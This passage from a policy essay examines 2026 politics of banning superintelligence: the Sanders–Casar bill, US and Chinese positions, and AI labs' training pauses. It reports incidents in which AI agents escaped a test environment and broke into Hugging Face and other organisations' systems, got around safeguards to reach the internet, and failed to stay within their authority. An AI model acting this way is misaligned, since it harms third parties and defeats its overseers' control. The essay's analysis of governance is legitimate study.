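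Britain's refusal is hard for realists to explain. The leading models are American and Chinese, so Britain has little prospect of a decisive lead and good reason to want nobody to have one, as it did with submarines in 1921. It may not want to upset the United States, or may hope for a share of the wealth. It may also think a ban in one country would achieve nothing. The government does not dismiss the danger. A minister said in a parliamentary answer that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", and pointed to the AI Security Institute's work gathering evidence on the risks (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

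In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 and 24 September. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would ban building AI that surpasses people across most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Developers would also have to stop work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. That threshold is ten times the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

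Under the bill Sanders and Casar introduced, violators could face 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". Sanders's press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Price calls this tactic grafting. The Red Cross used it when it compared lasers with gas.

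Both houses sent the bill to committees, and it has gone no further. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reported in early December that Sanders would revive it when the new Congress meets in January. He will have more allies there, since Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November. 80,000 Hours ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the swing. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat supported a ban, which is doubtful, an override would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

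### Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration published its AI strategy in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). He also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake.

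So Trump seems to have been praising AI in general, and his remark is weak evidence of what he thinks about machines that surpass people. The change of wording might still matter, because if the American government calls every chatbot superintelligence, campaigners will find it harder to make the word sound like a threat.

The policy evidence is less ambiguous. The Standard notes that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences for new models. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* adds that since June developers have had the option of showing the government their models before release. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord promises internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated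 Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. It covers how the companies manage AI and does not address whether they may build it.

The Chinese government talks more about control but has not proposed a ban either. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. President Xi Jinping used nearly the same words at a conference in Shanghai in 2026, according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). When Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The magazine mostly covers music and culture and reports these remarks second-hand, but they match China's earlier official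 line. China's leaders may think a powerful system can be built and controlled, in which case they have no reason to renounce it.

The United States and China agreed in late September to hold regular talks. Reuters reported that Washington calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Such talks could eventually lead to inspection, but so far neither country has accepted a limit on what it may build, as the claim predicts for leading states.

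### What people condemn

Much of the anger in 2026 followed particular incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had got into three organisations' systems. Campaigners could now point to a victim, which they had lacked before. Sobel called the danger an early warning shot, and Coxon resigned within weeks.

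Incidents also encourage narrow remedies. Anthropic lobbied for a bill that would let the government block a model's release only if it risked a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 people killed or injured. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, and a federal judge would decide. The measures that 80,000 Hours thinks could win large majorities in both parties are also narrow: stopping the theft of models, restricting chip sales to China, protecting whistleblowers, and requiring companies to report accidents and install "kill switches". A company could comply with all of them and still build superintelligence. This is what the claim predicts. Politicians condemn accidents partly because they lose little by doing so.

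Yet some of the condemnation is aimed at building superintelligence. The two bills would punish people for trying to build it even if nothing went wrong. Vice President J. D. Vance told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop," though the president he serves had promised to encourage them. Miotti argues that slowing down does nothing about the danger of extinction, and wants to ban only superintelligence while allowing other AI for defence and business. Governments would then have a partial substitute, as with CFCs, which makes his proposal easier to accept.

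The companies' language has also shifted. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because its benefits were enormous, its cost was falling and a ban would probably require worldwide surveillance. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest American labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence.

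They would raise those limits as safety methods improved, whereas Sanders wants a permanent ban. But they also said that OpenAI would give up superintelligence rather than lose human control by creating it, according to a Chinese-language account, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. If they meant it, they have accepted in principle that some AI should not be built. They didn't say what should happen to a company that broke the limits.

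Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the equipment, sees no need for a slowdown, as one would expect when a technology has strong defenders. Some Anthropic employees believe that humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, calls this view hotly contested, and Amodei rejects it.

### Are the pauses a sign of stigma?

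What companies did in 2026 is better evidence than what they said, because stopping work costs money. There were four main interruptions:

| Company and date | What it held back | Stated or reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks | Stronger safeguards, after the attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of most of its capable models | A model got around safeguards and reached the internet |
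| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authority |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model, until at least January | Security and safety work; no incident |

Axios reported the August pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the shelved release in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* covers the other two and quotes OpenAI as saying that its September pause came at a competitive cost.

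Stigma, fear of liability and ordinary caution would each affect a company's behavior differently. A cautious company stops over a particular fault and resumes once engineers have fixed it. One that fears lawsuits worries most about harm to outsiders and keeps records for its lawyers. A company that felt the stigma would be uneasy about the product even when it worked, so repairs wouldn't end its unease.

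OpenAI's interruptions look mostly like caution. Each followed a specific failure or a bad test result, and few customers would want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Fear of liability may have contributed, since the July attack harmed another company during what was supposed to be an internal test. That fear would have extended to training and testing as well as release. Anthropic's prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity" among the risks of buying its shares. Companies publish such warnings partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue, so the warning is not an admission that the product is wrong.

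Anthropic's delay in November is the most interesting case. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. He moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and was reassigning more than a hundred other employees. He also said Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it to help improve its successors. Fear of liability is a poor explanation, because Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they have obeyed safety rules.

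But the delay was for at least six weeks, and smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend it if he was unhappy with progress on safety in January, so he intended to train the model once he was satisfied. The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market. Investors didn't treat a short delay as a disaster. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day, though a favourable broker's report and the company's entry into a major index may explain the rise.

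A slowdown could also suit the company. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, points out that each new model costs more than the last, so a slower race would make it easier to see how the labs will turn a profit. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that would hold back its competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, because industries usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, and business loses influence over an issue once voters care about it. Moving engineers off work that earns money is also expensive, which makes it less likely that the company is pretending.

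The companies' behaviour fits the earlier example with a shared danger, in which each side holds back only if it trusts the other to do the same. OpenAI wants common standards so that careful companies don't lose to reckless ones, and Amodei thinks only a law can make everyone comply. The companies can't easily create that trust themselves, because an agreement among competitors to slow down might be an illegal cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.

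Public condemnation probably made the later pauses easier to announce, and it may have affected their timing, since they came after Coxon's resignation and Sobel's bill. OpenAI's August pause came before both. Condemnation has not yet made anyone stop for good. Anthropic's decision in January may show more. If the company starts training as soon as its security work is finished, caution is enough to explain the delay. If it finishes that work and still hesitates because of what the public or its own staff would think, that would be the first clear effect of a stigma on building.
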